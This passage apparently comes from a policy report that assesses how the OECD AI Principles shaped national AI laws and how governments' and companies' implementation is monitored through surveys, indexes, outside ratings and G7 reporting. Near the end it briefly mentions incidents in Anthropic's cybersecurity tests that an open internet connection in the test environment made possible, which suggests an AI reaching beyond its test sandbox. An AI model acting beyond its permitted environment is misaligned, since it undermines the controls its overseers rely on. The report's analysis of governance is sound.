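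OECD concepts can enter law indirectly through NIST's guidance. In Texas, a company that discovers a violation through its own review can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. But US policy has also moved away from the OECD's text. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change from its framework. A year earlier, the United States had agreed to add references to misinformation and environmental sustainability to the OECD's principles.

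The UK government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply and presented them as building on the OECD's. The principles, which initially had no statutory force, cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. None corresponds to the OECD's principle 1.1 on inclusive growth and sustainability. The government declined to adopt the OECD's definition of AI and instead described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. The OECD added adaptiveness to its definition eight months later, so the UK may have influenced the OECD on this point, though both could have drawn on the same technical discussions.

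Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, draws on both versions of the OECD definition. It defines an AI system as one that infers outputs for given objectives, with varying autonomy and adaptability, and that affects real and virtual environments. "Real" comes from the 2019 text, and inference and adaptability come from the 2023 revision. Korea's 2019 national strategy planned ethical standards in line with international norms, but this is too general to show much about the OECD's influence.

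Italy adopted the OECD's wording through EU law. The government's strategic programme for 2022 to 2024 called for Italian AI to be European AI, and the country's 2025 AI law refers to the definition in the AI Act. Listing Italy and the EU as separate cases of choosing the OECD's definition would therefore be double counting.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted on 23 November 2021, is a separate standard and, like the OECD's, is not binding. It applies to all UNESCO member states, which numbered 193 at the time and included China, India and Russia. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

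UNESCO has more members than the OECD, but they are not necessarily more committed to its text. They accepted it through a collective decision of their General Conference, whereas countries outside the OECD have to choose individually to adhere to the OECD Recommendation. UNESCO's text goes further in substance, as it opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, while the OECD's provisions prohibit no uses. It also has chapters on subjects such as gender, culture and health.

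UNESCO avoided a fixed definition of AI systems because any definition would need to change with the technology. It describes them loosely, as systems that process information in a way resembling intelligent behaviour. Legislators need to know which products a law covers, so UNESCO's text was much less useful to them, which probably helps explain why they copied the OECD's definition instead.

For values, however, UNESCO can be the closer source. Türkiye is an OECD member, but the values in its AI strategy for 2021 to 2025 include living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", a phrase from UNESCO's Recommendation. The strategy came out a few months before UNESCO adopted that text, so its writers presumably had a draft. Counting the strategy's references to transparency and accountability as evidence of OECD influence would miss this link to UNESCO.

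### Grading the evidence

Copied wording is the best evidence that drafters used an earlier text, especially if they cite it. A citation without copied wording shows that a government wanted to associate its policy with the OECD, but the policy might have been the same without the OECD's work. Similar principles are weak evidence, since fairness, transparency and accountability were already common themes in AI ethics before 2019.

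| Text | Link to the OECD | Evidence | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention | Near-identical definition, source named | Very strong | Binding on parties once in force |
| NIST framework | Adapted definitions, source named | Strong | Voluntary |
| US act of 2020 | 2019 definition, with changes | Strong | Binding, few duties on companies |
| EU AI Act | Near-identical definition, source not named | Strong, but influence ran both ways | Binding |
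| Texas act | Near-identical definition, source not named | Strong for the wording, unclear for the route | Binding |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Elements of both definitions | Moderate | Binding |
| UK white paper | Principles cited, different definition | Moderate | Policy |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Similar themes | Weak | Non-binding |

Comparing texts cannot show whether the drafters of the Texas law consulted the OECD Recommendation. They could have copied the definition from Colorado's law, whose drafters could have copied it from the EU's. The definition would still have originated with the OECD, but the Texas legislature would have adopted it for convenience rather than because of the OECD's authority.

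The broader claim that the principles have influenced national policy comes in large part from the OECD itself. In its notes to the Recommendation, the OECD cites the 2024 Report to Council, in which the committee responsible for the Recommendation concluded that the text is a "significant and useful international reference" in national policymaking. The Council of Europe's account is more independent, although the OECD took part in the treaty negotiations as an observer and many of the negotiating governments already adhered to the Recommendation.

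The evidence gives some confidence that the OECD provided legislators with a workable definition of AI. Several of the laws examined here took their definition from the OECD, but none took its main duties from the ten provisions. The AI Act's bans and high-risk rules, Texas's prohibitions and California's computing threshold all came from other sources.

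## What is known about whether governments and companies act on the Principles

The OECD knows a good deal about which AI policies governments have adopted and much less about whether those policies work. Most of its information comes from the governments themselves. It began a survey of national AI policies in 2020, and twice a year it invites a contact point in each participating jurisdiction to report new policies. The contact points fill in a form covering details such as the type of policy, its budget and its target groups. Their answers go into a public database on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the OECD's AI website.

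The Digital Policy Committee must also report to the Council. Its next report is due by May 2029, five years after the revision, and the one after that could come a decade later. No body can penalize an adherent for reporting nothing or for abandoning a policy it has reported.

### The 2024 review

In the 2024 Report to Council, the only full review so far, the OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. It drew on the database, two interim reports from 2021 and 2023, and a questionnaire it sent to national delegates in December 2023. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which the 46 adherents and the European Union had reported 850. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were developing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

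Some of the examples are substantial. Dutch public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights when they use algorithms. Canadian federal institutions must publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers of the algorithms they use.

These measures match the values-based principles, but that does not show that the principles caused them. The OECD's examples for transparency include a French law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, both adopted in 2016, three years before the Principles. Governments may also have written their national AI strategies without the Principles, since they had strong economic reasons to do so. China, which has never adhered to the Recommendation, published its national AI plan in 2017.

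Adherents, counting the EU, report about 18 initiatives each on average, compared with about seven for other jurisdictions. However, most adherents are rich countries whose officials are used to answering OECD surveys, which could explain the whole difference. Comparing countries before and after they adhered would be a better test, but only five have joined since May 2019, too few for a firm answer.

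The count also includes plans that were never carried out. The OECD cited Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as evidence of action on both the human rights and transparency principles, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

The questionnaire was meant to cover what the database could not, such as the difficulties governments faced. Most respondents reported that adhering had helped them, for example by guiding policy or aligning it with that of other countries, and a few were neutral. But few governments seem to have replied. The chart of the opportunities they see in advanced AI is based on 17 replies, and the chart of risks, as printed, on seven. "Seven" may be a misprint for "seventeen", because both questions were in the same questionnaire. Even 17 is little more than a third of the adherents, and the governments most engaged with the OECD's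 work were probably the most likely to answer. The OECD's statement that "most Adherents" regard disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks can therefore only refer to most of those that replied.

### Evaluations of national policies

Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University has checked the database entry by entry. The university's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Building Trust in AI* (2023) presents her main finding, that governments had evaluated fewer than 1% of the programmes they listed. The study's *Executive Summary* gives the details. In August 2022 the database held 814 initiatives, of which four were duplicates and about 30 were blank. Governments stated that they had evaluated 48 of the remaining 780. Aaronson looked for each evaluation:

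| What she found | Initiatives |
| --- | --- |
| An evaluation | 4 |
| A document labelled as an evaluation, without a methodology | 3 |
| No link to any evaluation | 27 |
| A report that did not assess whether the programme met its goals | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government site without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document that she could not translate | 1 |

She judged the four evaluations useful and credible but not completely independent. She also checked the database against national websites and sometimes found no trace of an action a government had reported, such as a public consultation.

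OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. They added that contact points don't always have complete information from every agency. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes had started decades earlier. That is fair, but it also weakens the case for the OECD's influence, because those programmes cannot have been a response to the 2019 Recommendation.

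Her figures are more than four years old, and governments may have evaluated more since. But the OECD still described monitoring and evaluation of national strategies as "rare" in its 2024 review, which relied on a later version of the same database.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD (2026) published a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index, on 19 February 2026. *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (Portulans Institute, 2025) describes such indexes as composite measures that track AI across various dimensions over time. There are many of them, but unlike most, the OECD's is meant to assess how far countries implement the Recommendation.

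The index has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments. According to the foreword of the technical paper, the OECD combines 28 AI-specific indicators. It first makes the data comparable and estimates missing values, then puts the indicators on a common scale, weights them and aggregates them.

A country's score depends partly on how the data are normalised. One common method gives the lowest country 0, the highest 1 and the others a value in proportion. If countries range from 20 to 120 on some indicator, a country at 70 scores 0.5. If the leader then rises to 220, that country's score drops to 0.25 even though its own figure is still 70. When missing data are filled with estimates, part of a country's score may also reflect the statistician's assumptions.

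The OECD does not intend the Index as a ranking or as "an absolute measure of implementation", and it advises caution in comparing years because the indicators may change. That caution is sensible, but it makes the Index less useful for tracking progress, one of its stated aims.

The technical paper contains results for 2023 and 2024. *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, reports large differences between countries and between components, and notes that the OECD tested the results for robustness. The Index covers only OECD members, all of which made the same political commitment, so something other than adherence must explain the differences between them. National wealth and the size of the technology sector are obvious candidates. The results also come too early to show much about the effects of the May 2024 revision.

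The larger gap is that no component of the OECD's *AI Index* covers the values-based principles. An earlier plan was for the index to use all ten provisions as its framework and to inform the 2024 review, but the published version is built on five and appeared almost two years after that review. A country could raise its index score by investing heavily in research, computing and training while its welfare agency used a scoring system that nobody could explain to claimants. No component is designed to capture that breach of principle 1.3, or to measure whether operators can override a system (1.4) or trace its decisions (1.5).

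The choice has a practical reason, which is that governments publish figures on research budgets and computing, but nobody collects comparable national data on how often companies explain a decision. The Index is designed so that the OECD can add indicators as they become available, and the OECD plans to extend coverage to other adherents. The Index does not yet cover Brazil, Egypt, Singapore or the other adherents outside the OECD.

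### An outside rating of countries

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group based in Washington, pays more attention to rights. It has rated countries every year since 2021. The first edition of its report applied 12 metrics to 30 countries. The fifth, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), covers 80 countries in almost 1,500 pages. More than 1,000 participants in the group's policy clinics contributed. CAIDP rates each country against the metrics and sorts them into tiers. Canada, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom led in 2025.

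Two of the group's long-standing questions are whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles and whether it is implementing them. Countries get credit for endorsement alone on the first question, so a good rating partly reflects endorsement and is not independent proof that endorsement works. Other questions cover different texts, including UNESCO's Recommendation and resolutions by privacy regulators on facial recognition and generative AI.

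Japan, for example, earns credit in CAIDP's index for its steady part in rule-making at the G7, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, according to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business. But Japan's 2025 AI law does not force companies to comply in any particular way and has no strong penalties. Taking part in international negotiations is worthwhile, but it does not by itself protect people whom AI systems treat unfairly.

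CAIDP also campaigns for particular policies. The recommendations it publishes with its ratings include bans on some AI systems, liability rules, support for the Council of Europe treaty and an obligation to terminate systems that humans can no longer control. Governments that prefer voluntary rules could reasonably object that the group rates them against its own policy agenda. But CAIDP is independent of governments, which is an advantage over the OECD's survey, in which each government describes its own record. The country reports are probably more useful than the tiers, because readers can check the sources (the 2025 edition has more than 7,000 footnotes) and weigh them differently.

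### What companies report

The Recommendation does not require companies to report. The nearest equivalent is the reporting framework for the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The code builds on the OECD AI Principles but is a separate document with 11 actions. At the G7's request, the OECD designed a questionnaire that organisations can use to describe publicly how they carry out the code.

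The framework opened in February 2025, and organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published 25 reports that year. The OECD launched a simpler version in late May 2026, partly to attract smaller firms and companies that deploy AI without developing the models. It received 31 reports between June and September, according to its November 2026 blog post *Inside AI risk management*. The increase does not show that more developers of advanced models are taking part, because the new version is also aimed at other companies.

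The questions fall under seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and see how each describes it. The incident management theme goes beyond the ten provisions.

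The first detailed findings concern AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by using software tools. *Governing agentic AI*, a December 2026 OECD post by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how their risk management covers agents throughout the lifecycle. Only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can access.

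Assessing the whole system matters because the fault behind the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was an open internet connection in the test environment, which an assessment of the model alone would not have found. The other 18 organisations may look at the whole system without having described it, so the number that follow the practice could be higher than the eight that reported it. The reports can also overstate good practice, because a company can truthfully tick a box for risk assessment even if its assessments are poor.

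Self-selection is another problem, because companies with weak practices can choose not to take part, and those that do take part have a commercial interest in looking responsible. This motive is explicit in the title of an OECD post about Salesforce's experience, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. The motive is not necessarily bad, since customers who compare reports could push companies to improve, but it gives companies a reason to describe their successes more fully than their failures.

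It is also unclear how much of what companies report is due to the G7 code. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the 2026 questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD guest post *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, 80% of the questions concern requirements that the EU regime covers, and 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, show strong or partial alignment. Ségerie and Salter welcome the overlap because companies can reuse evidence they prepared for EU compliance. But it also makes the effect of voluntary principles harder to measure, since a company may be reporting what the law already requires. Public reports still add something, because outsiders can hold a company to what it has published.

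### The complaint that the Principles are too general

In the 2024 review, some adherents told the OECD that they had trouble putting the Principles into practice, mainly because the values-based principles are too broad to turn easily into concrete measures. They also cited a lack of technical knowledge and money, and asked for detailed guidance by sector, technical standards, certification and better ways of monitoring progress. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from governments that support the text.

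Principle 1.3, which calls for "meaningful information" about AI systems, shows why compliance is hard to judge. One bank might tell a rejected applicant which three factors counted most against her, while another might send everyone the same leaflet on how credit models work. Both could claim to follow the principle, and its text gives a regulator little basis for deciding between them.

Defenders of the Recommendation reply that a general, non-binding text wins wider agreement and is quicker to revise. The claim about wider agreement is well supported. Forty-two governments accepted the Recommendation at once in 2019, whereas the Council of Europe's binding convention had only one ratification two years after its adoption.

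The evidence on speed is more mixed. A non-binding text is easier to revise, but revision still depends on the OECD's willingness to do it. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system quickly in 2023, and the change needed no ratification. But it left the ten provisions unchanged for five years, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, while the EU amended its binding AI Act about two years after adopting it.

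The OECD's narrow Recommendation on export credits is also non-binding, and adherents have implemented nearly all of it. This suggests that the AI Recommendation's lack of legal force is less of an obstacle than its lack of detail, though both sides tend to conflate the two. Adding detail would reduce agreement somewhat, but the OECD can put it in separate documents that governments and companies can choose to use.

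The OECD has begun to provide the kind of practical help that adherents had asked for. In January 2026, about two years after the questionnaire, two of its committees approved the Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, the guidance helps businesses manage AI risks and build trustworthy value chains. It is too recent for anyone to know how many companies follow it.

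### US policy since 2025

The United States appears to still adhere to the Recommendation, since it remains an OECD member and has not announced a withdrawal from the text. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a federal shift towards deregulation, even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named the OECD among the international bodies that have proposed frameworks for governing AI, and said that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. The plan did not reject the OECD AI Principles by name. Much of it fits their recommendations to governments, including its support for research, open-source models, computing infrastructure and worker training. It conflicts mainly with the values-based principles, especially the 2024 additions on misinformation and environmental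 sustainability.

The United States therefore now seems to support the Principles selectively, though it has not formally broken with them. The OECD's procedures are poorly suited to detecting such a change. Governments choose which policies to report to the database, and the Index has no component for the principles the United States has moved away from. The United States would still get credit on the Index for its research and computing.
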